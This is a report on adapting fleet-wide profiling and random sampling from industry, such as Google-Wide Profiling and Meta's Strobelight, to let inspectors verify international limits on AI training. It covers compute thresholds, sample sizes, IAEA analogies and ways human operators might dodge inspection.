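# Fleet-wide profiling in industry as a model for inspecting AI training by sample

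## Profiling and inspection by sample

Profiling means measuring a computer program while it runs, usually to find out which parts take the most time. Engineers first profiled single programs on single machines, but large computing companies now profile whole data centers. Every machine runs a daemon, a background program that collects measurements and answers remote requests, and at any moment the company records a small random selection of its machines. In *Google-Wide Profiling*, Google's engineers reported that their system's overhead, the share of computing time lost to profiling, was negligible. According to *SysOM-AI* (2026), a paper on a later profiler for AI training, Google's system pioneered this kind of always-on profiling; Meta's Strobelight is a similar system.

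Some researchers want governments to agree on limits to AI training, and someone would have to check compliance. An outside body might be able to do this with the same method, looking at a few chips at random moments. In this report, the operator is the company or state body that runs the chips, and the inspector is the outside body that checks whether the operator keeps an agreement. The fleet is all the machines an operator runs, or all those an agreement covers.

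Nearly all the evidence on fleet profiling comes from companies watching their own machines. Their engineers want the profiler to work, and nobody there has much reason to fool it. An operator hiding a training run would want to fool it, so an inspector could use the same random-sampling math but could not trust the records as much.

### A training run, step by step

An AI model consists largely of weights, often billions of numbers that training adjusts. A training run repeats the same step a very large number of times, each time on another batch of data. In the forward pass, the model makes predictions on the batch. In the backward pass, the software calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error. The optimizer update then uses those results to change the weights.

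Training a large model on a single chip would take far too long, so operators spread the run over thousands of GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing. Each GPU handles a share of the batch, a part of the model, or both. The GPUs exchange results within every step and wait for one another before going on, which is why engineers call such training bulk-synchronous. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts AI development as large-scale when it uses thousands of high-end chips over multiple months.

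This repetition helps an inspector. The GPUs in a run do much the same work at the same time, so one of them is a fair guide to the others, and a few seconds of the run look much like a few seconds three weeks later. But the work can have gaps. PyTorch (2022), the project behind a widely used software library for AI, published a case from Meta in which a training job left its GPU idle for more than half of the time. The data did not fit in memory, so the GPU had to wait whenever the machine read in a new portion. An inspector who looked during one of those waits would have seen an idle chip.

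Inference, which means running a finished model to answer users, needs only the forward pass. Training also needs a backward pass, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, according to Rahman and Tajdari (2026) in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They treat the extra energy as a physical constraint on any operator who tries to disguise training as something else.

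### Kernels, counters, stack samples and traces

A kernel is one program launched on a GPU, such as a matrix multiplication. Software like PyTorch describes a model in mathematical terms, and a lower layer (CUDA, on Nvidia's chips) turns that description into kernels. A training step runs on the GPU as a long sequence of kernels that changes little from one step to the next.

A counter is a running total kept by the hardware, such as active cycles or energy used. Monitoring software reads counters at intervals, along with momentary readings such as temperature and power draw. Rahman and Tajdari took nine similar readings once a second and found no measurable slowdown. An engineer can learn from these readings how hard a chip is working, but very little about what it is working on. In the Meta case, the GPU's main computing units were 9.1% utilized and its Tensor Cores, the units built for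 fast matrix arithmetic, were idle. These readings were enough to show that the job ran badly, and the engineers then collected a trace.

A stack sample records the function a processor was running at one instant, the function that called it, and so on outward. Stack samples work well for ordinary processors but reveal less about GPU work, because the host processor launches a kernel and carries on without waiting for the result. PyTorch's *Automated trace collection and analysis* (2023) gives this as the reason recording GPU work requires support from the GPU's side, which Nvidia provides through a software library.

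A trace is a timed record of the kernels that one or more GPUs ran during a short window. Meta's tools Kineto and Dynolog collect traces from running jobs on request. When Meta's engineers looked at a trace of the badly performing job, they could divide it roughly into data loading, forward pass, backward pass and optimizer. PyTorch had labelled its own common functions on the trace, which helped them do this. An operator who wanted to hide what a job was doing could remove those labels.

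Electrical measurements also point to the whole step as the natural unit. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the power draw of a single GPU for five seconds at a time and found that the optimizer update made training particularly recognizable. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) follows them in counting a five-second window as training only if it holds at least one complete optimizer step. The working assumption here is that a trace covering a whole training step normally lets an analyst recognize training. The section "Judging what a trace proves" tests this assumption.

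### Why a random sample works

Suppose a processor spends 5% of its time compressing files. An engineer stops it at 1,000 random instants and notes each time which function is running. Compression will be running at about 50 of them. Chance will typically move the count by about 7 in either direction (the square root of 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95 is 6.9), so the engineer will usually estimate a share between 4.3% and 5.7% without timing the compression. The precision depends on the number of samples and hardly at all on whether they come from an hour of work or a year of it.

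The profiler has to sample at random instants. If a program compresses something every ten milliseconds and the profiler samples exactly every ten milliseconds, the engineer may see compression in every sample or in none.

The same reasoning works for a fleet, except that each sample is a random chip at a random moment instead of just a random instant. The unit is the chip-day, which is one chip working for one day. A fleet of 10,000 chips has 300,000 chip-days in a 30-day month. A hidden training run on 1,000 of those chips for 15 days uses 15,000 chip-days, so its chip-time share, its fraction of the fleet's total, is 5%. If an inspector draws a random chip and moment 1,000 times, about 50 draws will land on the run. A run on 500 chips for the whole month has the same share and would also attract about 50 draws, so using fewer chips for longer does not hide a run from this kind of sample.

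An inspector also needs less from the sample than an engineer does. The engineer wants the percentage, which a handful of samples would estimate poorly. The inspector may need only one sample that falls on a forbidden run and reveals it, so the figure that matters is the detection probability, the chance of at least one such hit. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes this as the main efficiency of sampling against an operator who wants to stay hidden, because the operator has to escape every sample while the inspector has to catch only one instance of cheating. Getting that one hit can still take many samples. If the hidden run's share is 5%, twenty samples will include one from it on average, but often none.

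### Two things called sampling

Profiling engineers use "sampling" for two different choices. Fleet sampling is the choice of which machines to profile, and when. Event sampling is the choice of how often to record data on a machine being profiled.

If a profiler picks 10 machines at random from a fleet of 10,000 and takes 100 stack samples a second from each for ten seconds, it collects 10,000 stack samples. The 1,000 from each machine are not independent samples of the fleet, because a machine will almost always run the same job for the whole ten seconds, so the inspector's sample size is ten. Raising the rate to 1,000 a second would produce ten times as many records but would not change the chance of sampling a machine that is running a hidden training run.

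A trace lists every kernel in its window, so it involves no event sampling of kernels. It can still be part of a very sparse fleet sample, with a few seconds from one GPU representing weeks of work on thousands. Luu's *Sampling v. tracing* contrasts sampling profilers, which aggregate events into averages, with tracing, which captures every event. "Sampling" there means event sampling, not fleet sampling. Tracing a fleet sample suits inspection because recognizing a training step depends on seeing its phases in order, and averaging loses that order.

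### What the inspector wants to know

The inspector has to determine whether a forbidden training run is under way on a given set of chips. AMC Insights (2026), comparing AI treaties with chemical weapons inspections, observes that sarin has no civilian use, while a GPU cluster can train both medical models and cyberweapons. Finding the chips therefore does not prove a violation, and the inspector also has to learn what they are being used for.

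Rahman and Tajdari ask a narrower question, whether a monitored GPU is being used for training. Detecting training would not prove a violation, because an agreement may permit some training. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. The treaty would prohibit the largest training runs, supervise medium-sized ones and leave small ones alone. Under such rules, an inspector would have to determine the size of the run that one GPU's trace came from.

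Random sampling is also limited to chips on the inspector's list. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) treat finding hidden chips as a separate problem from monitoring known ones, and one that gets harder as the amount of computing needed for a violation shrinks. They cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Inspectors cannot sample the remaining chips until someone finds them.

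### Why not watch every chip all the time

An inspector could perhaps use GPU counters. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier used counter readings available on every recent Nvidia GPU to distinguish training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the most difficult disguised workloads. The scheme also assumes that the operator cannot tamper with the readings, which would require hardware protection.

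Traces hold more information, but collecting them slows training more. *ARGUS* (2026) reports that PyTorch's own profiler lengthened each training step by 20% to 44% when left on, while the paper's own tracing system added less than 2%. A purpose-built tool may therefore make the slowdown acceptable. But the traces from every chip in every data center would still have to be stored and examined for as long as the agreement lasted.

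Refusal is the harder problem. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) write that code, in which they include model weights and designs, could in some futures be as sensitive as the location of a country's nuclear weapons. A trace contains no weights, but it can still reveal sensitive information. *InferNet* (2023) examines how GPU profiles, even aggregated ones, can reveal a neural network's design. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows foreign inspectors' physical access to be less extensive at sensitive sites, and their commentary concedes that militaries and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all.

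Sampling eases some of these objections more than others. It cuts the cost roughly in proportion to the number of traces. It also hides most of the operator's day-to-day activity from the inspector, such as which jobs run when and for how long. It does much less to protect the secrecy of any one model, because a training run is so repetitive that a single trace can represent the whole run and therefore reveal much of its design.

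The alternative to monitoring is to switch chips off, since chips without power cannot train anything. The draft treaty would have operators do this with hardware whose use the inspectors cannot verify. Scher and Thiergart point out that this would be a serious loss where the chips provide valuable or critical services. Sampling is attractive mainly because it might let permitted work continue.

### Two literatures

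The treaty literature does not appear to name the profilers that companies use. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and sorted the measures for keeping known facilities within the rules into 15 kinds, including on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, on-chip and off-chip verification mechanisms, and the rerunning of declared workloads. Software profilers are not among the 15. But the kinds are broad, and a profiler might fit under "on-chip verification mechanisms", so one of the eight proposals may still mention profilers in passing.

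The texts come close to describing fleet-wide profiling in places. Baker and colleagues suggest that chips could log traces of their activities for confidential analysis, but they would rely on security features built into the chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might build on the "light-touch monitoring" of customers' workloads that cloud companies already do, but don't name a tool. Random sampling is more familiar in this literature. Baker and colleagues note that past and proposed verification methods often rely on it, and that small violations can get lost in the statistical noise.

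One oversight method, Wave, does use an engineering profiler. It reads performance data through Nvidia's Nsight Compute to distinguish families of inference work. Wave is a technical method for overseeing models, not a treaty proposal, and Rahman and Tajdari report that it adds 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time. On the industrial side, the closest work is *Penrose* (2025), on privacy-preserving performance profiling of GPUs held by other people.

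Comparing fleet profiling with treaty inspection therefore means combining two bodies of work that developed separately. Engineers have measured the overhead of profiling thousands of machines whose owner wants the results. Verification researchers have studied operators who cheat, but mostly with instruments other than profilers in mind. Nobody appears to have tested a fleet profiler on an operator who was hiding a training run.

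## Setting the target: how large a run, how surely, how soon

Before choosing how many chips to sample, an inspector needs three numbers: the size of the smallest forbidden training run the inspection must catch, the required probability of catching it, and the longest acceptable delay between its start and its discovery. A smaller run uses less chip-time, so catching it takes more samples (the section "Calculating how many traces catch a training run" gives the formula). A higher detection probability also takes more samples, and a shorter delay means collecting them sooner. In *Proving the Negative*, an article on what AI agreements can learn from arms control, Daley (2026) expects governments to argue over the same three numbers.

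### How nuclear inspectors set theirs

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states are not diverting uranium or plutonium from civilian use into weapons. Its size target is the significant quantity, roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive device. The 2022 edition of its *Safeguards Glossary* lists this as 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium, which needs further enrichment before it can be used in a bomb. These amounts allow for the material a weapons program would lose in processing.

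The delay target starts from the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into finished metal parts for a bomb. The IAEA estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form, one to three months for the same material in used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. These estimates assume that the state has already built the plants, tested the processes and made the rest of the bomb. In the 2001 edition of its glossary, the IAEA aimed to detect diversion of roughly these classes of material within one month, three months and one year, respectively. These goals match the conversion times only loosely, since a state that diverted plutonium metal could finish the parts well within a month.

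The 2001 edition also gives the detection probabilities the IAEA used to plan its checks of nuclear accounts: 90% for "high" and 20% for "low". The IAEA usually kept the false-alarm probability at 5% or less. Weapons physics explains the 8 kilograms and engineering explains the conversion times, but the glossary gives no such reason for 90% or 20%. The IAEA selected them in advance as inputs to its sampling plans. By the 2022 edition, it was setting performance targets state by state, for example the required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a certain period.

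The IAEA plans for states that take a significant quantity of nuclear material all at once and for states that take it a little at a time. An operator hiding a training run could similarly use many chips for a few days or a few chips for many months.

Clear targets have not made the inspections reliable everywhere. Patrick Roberts notes that the IAEA lacks the resources to meet its timeliness goals at every facility. Roberts adds that in the four most prominent recent cases of illicit nuclear activity, the agency appeared to meet those goals formally while the countries continued the activity. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, traces the worst failures to a system that concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. A sampling target for known chips likewise doesn't cover training on chips that inspectors don't know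 about.

### Why AI has no significant quantity

The IAEA listed the same significant quantities in 2001 and 2022, because the amount of plutonium a bomb needs does not change. The nearest equivalent for AI would be the amount of computation that produces a dangerous model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications a chip performs. But the FLOP needed for a given level of ability falls as developers find better training methods, and nobody has established what level of ability should count as dangerous.

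In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes this as a challenge to the industry's intuitions. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) called it really bad news for most proposed agreements that rely on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied there that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. Nesov guessed that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods found since then could produce an equal model with about 10^26. If so, a limit of 2 × 10^26 would have blocked Fable 5.0 when Anthropic trained it but would now allow an equally capable model.

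AI companies have started to look for a better measure than FLOP. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies adopt common limits partly in terms of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as a basis for limits. One is that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems. Loss would also be awkward to check by sampling, since a trace does not show how well the model was predicting.

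### Thresholds in laws and proposals

Laws and policy proposals have used round numbers of FLOP as thresholds. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and gives its developer extra safety duties. California's law on frontier AI starts at 10^26. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes rules for models above 10^25 FLOP, but only from companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The thresholds determine who has to test and report, but training above them remains legal.

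The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and supervise those between 10^22 and 10^24. The ceiling is a tenth of the EU threshold, so the treaty would ban the training of every model that the EU presumes to be risky.

By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 published models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. The first on its list above 10^26 was xAI's Grok-3, at about 4.6 × 10^26. The largest training run Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026 was xAI's Grok 4, at roughly 5 × 10^26. Epoch AI also found that training compute for frontier language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who speculated from Anthropic's total computing supply that its Mythos model took around 10^27. McCandlish's statement covers only "most" Claude models, so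 it doesn't rule this out.

All these figures are uncertain. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, points out that companies rarely publish their training compute, that outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of up to 30, and that nobody has even a crude estimate for almost all the leading models of the past year. A 30-fold error would exceed the gap between the EU's threshold and California's. So governments cannot simply look up how much compute a dangerous model took and set the limit below it.

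### From FLOP to chip-days

An inspector samples chips and moments, so the size target has to be converted from FLOP to chip-days. A chip that does 10^15 FLOP per second does 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP in a day, so a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 116,000 chip-days. That speed is close to that of Nvidia's H800, a version of its H100 for the Chinese market, which Epoch AI lists with a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second.

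According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of about 2 million H100s. Each of these newer chips is therefore as fast as about 2.5 H100s, or roughly 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second, which serves here as the speed of a current chip.

No chip runs at peak speed throughout training, because it spends part of its time waiting for data or other chips. Epoch AI assumes chips reach 15% to 35% of their peak in pretraining and 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning. The last column of the table uses 30%.

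| Size of run (FLOP) | Chip-days at 10^15 FLOP per second, flat out | Chip-days on a current chip, flat out | Chip-days on a current chip at 30% of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 11,600 | 4,630 | 15,400 |
| 10^25 | 116,000 | 46,300 | 154,000 |
| 10^26 | 1.16 million | 463,000 | 1.54 million |
| 10^27 | 11.6 million | 4.63 million | 15.4 million |

The hidden run in the first section's example, 1,000 chips for 15 days, would therefore use almost 10^24 FLOP on current chips. It was easy to sample because the fleet had only 10,000 chips. In a fleet of a million current chips, a run of that size would take up only about 0.05% of a month's 30 million chip-days. A run of 10^25 FLOP would take up about 0.5%, and one of 10^26 about 5%. Lowering the threshold tenfold makes a given sample ten times less likely to land on a run of threshold size.

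Better hardware also makes a fixed threshold harder to enforce. At full speed, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes 116,000 chip-days on chips that do 10^15 FLOP per second, but only 46,300 on current chips. In a fleet with the same number of chips, the inspector would therefore need 2.5 times as many samples to hit the run equally often.

Reinforcement learning, by contrast, gives the inspector more chip-days to sample, because a given number of FLOP takes three times as many chip-days at 10% of peak as at 30%. But reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, so many of those samples might contain nothing that looks like training.

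### The delay

The AI counterpart of conversion time is the time an operator needs to finish the run. Daley argues that an inspection system that finds a forbidden run after the operator has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". An operator needs only more chips to finish sooner. With 5,000 current chips running at 30% of peak performance, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about a month. With 100,000 chips, it takes about a day and a half, and a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 15 days.

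The delay target therefore depends on how many chips an operator could put on one run. An operator with 10,000 current chips needs about five months for 10^26 FLOP, so monthly results would leave time to act. For an operator with 100,000 chips, monthly results could come too late. A random sample can still catch a run spread over more chips, but the run finishes sooner, which leaves much less time to analyze the traces, ask the operator for an explanation and decide what to do.

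Detecting a run early also takes more samples. If the inspector wants to find a 10^26 run before it is half finished, only the first 770,000 of its 1.54 million chip-days count, so the run is as hard to catch as a 5 × 10^25 run with no deadline.

### Three rules that need different evidence

An agreement might forbid all training on certain chips, such as those in a data center reserved for inference. In principle, the inspector then only needs to recognize training, whatever the size of the run. But the parties still have to choose the smallest run worth catching, because no practical sample would reliably find an engineer's ten-minute test, even though it would break the rule.

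A rule against runs above a threshold is harder to check, because it permits smaller ones. The inspector has to find out how many chips are working on the run, how fast and for how long, and a few seconds of data from one GPU are not enough to determine this. To show that an operator has passed 10^25 FLOP on current chips, the inspector would have to attribute about 154,000 chip-days to the same run. An operator could also stop just below the threshold, save the weights and call the continuation a new run, or divide the work among several companies. The agreement would need a rule for adding such pieces together.

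Under a rule against undeclared runs, the operator lists its training in advance and the inspector compares each trace with the list. A training run that matches no declaration is evidence of a violation. Such a rule may cover all training or only training above a threshold. Daley's main example bans the United States and China from any run above a set amount of computation unless they declare it and open it to monitoring. The inspector needs declarations detailed enough to show which chips should be doing what, and operators may not want to reveal that. Baker and colleagues similarly divide verification into checking that declared uses comply with the rules and checking that there are no undeclared ones. The section "Judging what a trace proves" discusses how much a single hit proves under each rule.

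Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting the share of compute that AI companies spend on making their models more capable. Each company would log all its workloads in GPU-hours, and Dean and Larsen argue that extra auditing could hold the error to about 6% even if companies try to cheat. Finding one sample of capabilities work would not show a violation, since some of that work would be legal. The inspector would need to measure its share of compute accurately, which is the kind of measurement engineers built fleet profilers to make.

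### Political judgements

Early in 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed on-site inspections. Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington asked for seven. According to Daley, both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty the government should accept, and neither came from a technical expert. More inspections would have given more assurance, but also more opportunities to spy. The talks had other sticking points, and the treaty that the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

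Choosing a detection probability for AI is a similar judgement. A 50% chance of being caught might deter an operator with a lot to lose, but not one that expects a hidden run to bring a lasting lead. The inspector cannot learn which kind of operator it faces by measuring GPUs. The IAEA took account of trust in its own goals in 2001, when it allowed longer detection times for states where it had concluded that there was no undeclared material or activity.

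In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues looked for this sort of influence across 31 arms control agreements, scoring the strength of each one's verification from 0 to 100. Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher on average than those on low-risk ones, so danger seems to matter. But the Biological Weapons Convention scored only 18.8, while the Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries fly over one another's territory to observe, scored 36.5. Wan and colleagues think the politics of the negotiations explains such outliers better than the danger of the weapons does. The scores depend on weights the researchers chose, so small differences mean little.

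Technical evidence still limits what governments can reasonably ask for. In a fleet of a million chips, a government that wants to catch runs of 10^24 FLOP has to accept about a hundred times as many samples as one that only wants to catch runs of 10^26. But people who want no agreement can also use evidence about evasion. During the test-ban debate, opponents pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was real, and they emphasized the assumptions that made it look easiest. Daley expects similar arguments over compute thresholds, in which some critics will point out real defects and others will demand a standard that no inspector could meet.

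Daley proposes that governments test methods together before their negotiating positions become fixed. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and trying out techniques that later became part of the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks AI moves too fast for such a long process and suggests short rounds of testing, perhaps starting with separate national exercises, to find out what each method can detect, what information it reveals and how quickly it gives warning.

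## Choosing which machines to profile, and when

Once the parties have agreed on a target, the inspector has to choose which chips to record, and when. Google and Meta continually make a similar choice, and both do so at random. Google's system draws a random sample of machines from a central list. Meta's gives each machine a chance of selection and adjusts that chance daily to collect the amount of data the company wants.

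### From one machine to a fleet

The method grew out of a profiler for single machines. *Continuous Profiling* (Anderson, Berc and colleagues, 1997) described DCPI, which Digital Equipment Corporation designed to run all the time on working computers. DCPI interrupted each processor about 5,200 times a second and recorded which instruction that processor had reached. Most programs ran 1% to 3% slower as a result.

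DCPI varied the gap between interruptions so that they would not synchronize with a loop in the program. It drew each gap at random from between 60K and 64K cycles (1K is 1,024), which gives about 5,200 samples a second on a processor running at 333 million cycles a second. DCPI had a few blind spots in low-level code that ran with interruptions switched off, and it credited the time spent there to whichever instruction came next. The engineers accepted this because it had little effect on their statistics. An inspector could not accept a blind spot so readily, because an operator who knew about it could hide work there.

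Running DCPI on every machine in a fleet of 100,000 would use the computing capacity of 1,000 to 3,000 machines. Google's engineers wanted the same kind of information with much less overhead, and *Google-Wide Profiling* describes their system as, in theory, an extension of DCPI to data centers.

### How Google draws its sample

Google keeps a central database that lists the name and basic hardware of every machine in the fleet. A program called the collector fetches this list at regular intervals and draws a random sample of machines from it. It then remotely switches on profiling on those machines and retrieves the results.

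Profiling one machine takes a few minutes because the collector gathers several kinds of data in turn. It might count one type of hardware event for a few seconds, then another, and then measure memory use or the time programs spend waiting for one another. The collector stops profiling if too many errors occur, to protect running services. An inspector could not adopt that rule unchanged, since an operator could cause errors on purpose to stop the profiling.

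A daemon on every machine answers the collector's requests. Most measurements of a whole machine require administrator rights, which remote users lack, so the daemon controls who may profile the machine and limits the sampling rate. It also records details of the machine's state that engineers need to interpret the profile.

Google also profiles its applications from the inside. Most of them include a shared library with a small web server that can start a profiler on request. An operator hiding a training run would have no reason to include such a library, so an inspector would have to rely on measurements from outside the program.

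Raw profiles contain memory addresses, which mean little until they are matched to function names. Google removes the names from most programs before installing them, to save disk space and network traffic, and stores complete copies elsewhere. A separate set of a few hundred machines does the matching afterwards, because one day's profiles would take weeks to process in sequence. Some software, including Java programs, generates code while it runs, and nobody can match the addresses of that code later because no stored copy exists. An inspector without the operator's stored copies would have this difficulty with every program.

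By 2010 the system was collecting profiles every day from several thousand applications on thousands of servers. For *Profiling a warehouse-scale computer* (2015), Darago, Hazelwood and colleagues studied live jobs on more than 20,000 Google machines over three years. Google still uses the system, but *Atys* (2025), a paper on another profiler, notes that little information about Google's system is public.

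### Why Google samples twice

Google's system uses both kinds of sampling from the first section, fleet sampling to choose machines and event sampling to limit what it records on each one. With event sampling alone, the profiler would run on every machine all the time. That would use too many resources at a normal sampling rate, and a rate low enough to avoid this would give engineers too little data to examine any single machine.

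Some companies collect little data from each process so that they can cover all of them. *What is Continuous Profiling?*, documentation from the profiler vendor Polar Signals, describes watching every process all the time at a very low rate, such as 19 samples a second.

Sampling a few machines but recording every event on them could slow those machines badly. *Performance Tip of the Week #60* (Kennelly, 2022) describes a Google profiler that recorded every data compression operation while it was switched on. It slowed programs so much that major services turned it off, and could use it again only after engineers changed it to record a subset of the operations.

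Google's engineers used benchmark programs to find sampling rates that would never slow a machine by more than a few percent. They also left full call stacks out of the whole-machine profiles and used other machines to match code addresses to function names. They put the total overhead across the fleet at less than 0.01%.

Both figures can be true because the collector profiles so few machines at a time. Suppose profiling slows a machine by 2%, and the collector profiles one machine in 200 at any moment. The fleet then loses 2% × 1/200, or 0.01%, of its computing time. In a fleet of 20,000 machines, the collector would profile 100 at a time. If each visit lasted five minutes, it could make 28,800 visits a day, more than one per machine.

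This averaging may not work for a large training run, because its GPUs wait for one another. A 2% slowdown on one server could slow the whole run by up to 2% during the recording. There is more on this problem in the section "Choosing how much to record, and what it costs".

### How Google tested the profiles

Google's engineers had no complete record of the fleet's work to compare with their sample, and the work changed constantly. So they tested the profiles indirectly, by checking whether the profiles were stable over time and agreed with performance data from other sources.

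One measure of stability was entropy, which is higher when processor time is spread more evenly across many programs. For example, 1,000 programs with equal shares have an entropy of about 10 bits. A sudden change in entropy from one day to the next suggests a real change in the fleet's work or a sample that is too small. But entropy stays the same if two programs swap shares, so the engineers also added up the differences between the shares of the largest entries in two profiles.

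These tests are useful for programs that take up a lot of the fleet's time, but they reveal little about small ones. The previous section's run of almost 10^24 FLOP would take up 0.05% of a million-chip fleet's time over a month. Adding it would change the entropy by less than 0.01 bits, so the profiles could look stable whether or not the sample had caught the run.

### Strobelight's run probability

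Meta's Strobelight manages profilers on every production server. When Meta described it in January 2025, it had 42, including profilers for memory, Python and Java programs, and GPUs. Engineers can start a profiler when they need one or schedule it to run regularly. A few run on every server by default, but only from time to time. Strobelight also queues requests and prevents two profilers from using the same hardware counter at once.

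A team that schedules a profiler specifies how many samples it wants per hour, and Strobelight works out how often to run the profiler. In Meta's example, an invented service called Soft Server runs on 1,000 hosts and needs 40,000 samples an hour. Strobelight gives every host a run probability, the chance that the profiler will run there in a given period, so a small random group of hosts supplies all the samples, rather than each host supplying 40.

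The right run probability depends on how busy the hosts are, because an idle processor produces few samples. Strobelight therefore starts with a low value. Suppose one run yields 1,000 samples and the initial probability is 1% an hour. About 10 hosts would then run the profiler each hour and produce 10,000 samples, a quarter of the target.

The next day, Strobelight compares the number of samples with the target and adjusts the probability. Meta says only that the math is very simple, but the obvious rule is to multiply the old probability by the target and divide by the number of samples collected. This would raise the probability from 1% to 4%, enough for 40 runs and 40,000 samples an hour. If the service later became busier and each run yielded 1,600 samples, the hourly total would reach 64,000 and the next adjustment would lower the probability to 2.5%. Meta makes these adjustments daily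 for every service.

At 4% an hour, about 38% of hosts would go a whole day without running the profiler, but only about one in 1,000 would go a whole week. Soft Server's engineers would therefore have data from nearly all of them within a week.

An inspector should not aim for a set number of samples, as Strobelight does. For finding a hidden training run, 40,000 samples from 40 hosts amount to only 40 draws. Adjusting the probability of profiling each day would also give the operator some control over the inspection, because the operator could lower that probability by making its servers produce more samples each time they are profiled. The inspector would be safer fixing the number of draws in advance.

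### Weights

Strobelight profiles some services more often than others, so raw sample counts are misleading. Suppose a second service also runs on 1,000 hosts and uses as much processor time as Soft Server, but has a run probability of 1% an hour instead of 4%. If each run yields 1,000 samples, Strobelight will collect 40,000 an hour from Soft Server and 10,000 from the other service, so Soft Server will seem to use four times as much processor time.

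Strobelight corrects this by giving each sample a weight. The standard weight is one divided by the probability of collecting the sample. Each Soft Server sample counts as 1 / 0.04 = 25 samples, and each sample from the other service counts as 1 / 0.01 = 100. Both weighted totals come to a million. If the profiler also recorded events less often on some hosts, the weights would have to include that difference. According to Kennelly, Google's profilers similarly have to "unsample" their data, normally before returning it, so that users don't have to do the calculation.

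An inspector would need sampling weights to measure how much of a fleet's time goes to some kind of work, for example to enforce a cap on the share of compute used for improving models. With these weights, the inspector could sample more often from clusters that seem likelier to hold a forbidden run and still get an unbiased estimate for the whole fleet.

Weights are irrelevant to catching a hidden run, because one hit is enough. The inspector should look instead at the lowest chance of selection anywhere in the fleet. In the first section's example, 1,000 evenly spread draws would hit the hidden run about 50 times. If the inspector instead makes 800 draws in one half of the fleet and 200 in the other, the run would be hit about 80 times if it were in the first half but only about 20 times if it were in the second. An operator who knew the plan would choose the second half. Unequal draws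 help the inspector only if the operator doesn't know about them or cannot easily move the run.

### The same method on GPUs

Company profilers for AI chips have adopted parts of this design. Google's *XProf* (2026) triggers recording remotely and matches the results to parts of the model afterwards. Google puts the profiler's overhead at well under 0.3% on TPUs.

Alibaba's system is closer to fleet sampling. *Herschel* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a profiler for the company's AI inference services. A central program chooses which running copies of a model to record and when, and a daemon on each machine carries out the plan. The profiler can attach to a running program and detach from it without a restart. A recording typically lasts 30 seconds. In Alibaba's typical workloads, each recording captured at least ten complete inference steps, and half captured more than 700.

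Herschel collected about 17,000 traces in six months, or roughly 93 a day, covering more than 120 variants of AI models and more than ten types of chip. A modest number of short traces can therefore cover a varied fleet, at least when its owner chooses what to record.

Other companies have decided against random sampling. *ARGUS* describes a system that runs continuously inside every training process and condenses the kernel records from each window into a summary of a few kilobytes. Meta's *Zoomer* (2025) profiles a training job automatically at about steps 550 to 555, once the job has settled after starting, so engineers can compare jobs at the same stage.

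### Random times

An inspector could not use a fixed moment like Zoomer's. If operators knew that the inspector always recorded step 550, they could make that step look however they liked. A fixed time of day would be just as weak. Meta warns that profiling hosts at noon every day would hide changes in traffic, and Meta does not have to worry about anyone exploiting the schedule. If an inspector recorded the first 30 seconds of every hour, an operator could pause a hidden run for those 30 seconds and lose less than 1% of the run's time, plus whatever the pausing and restarting took.

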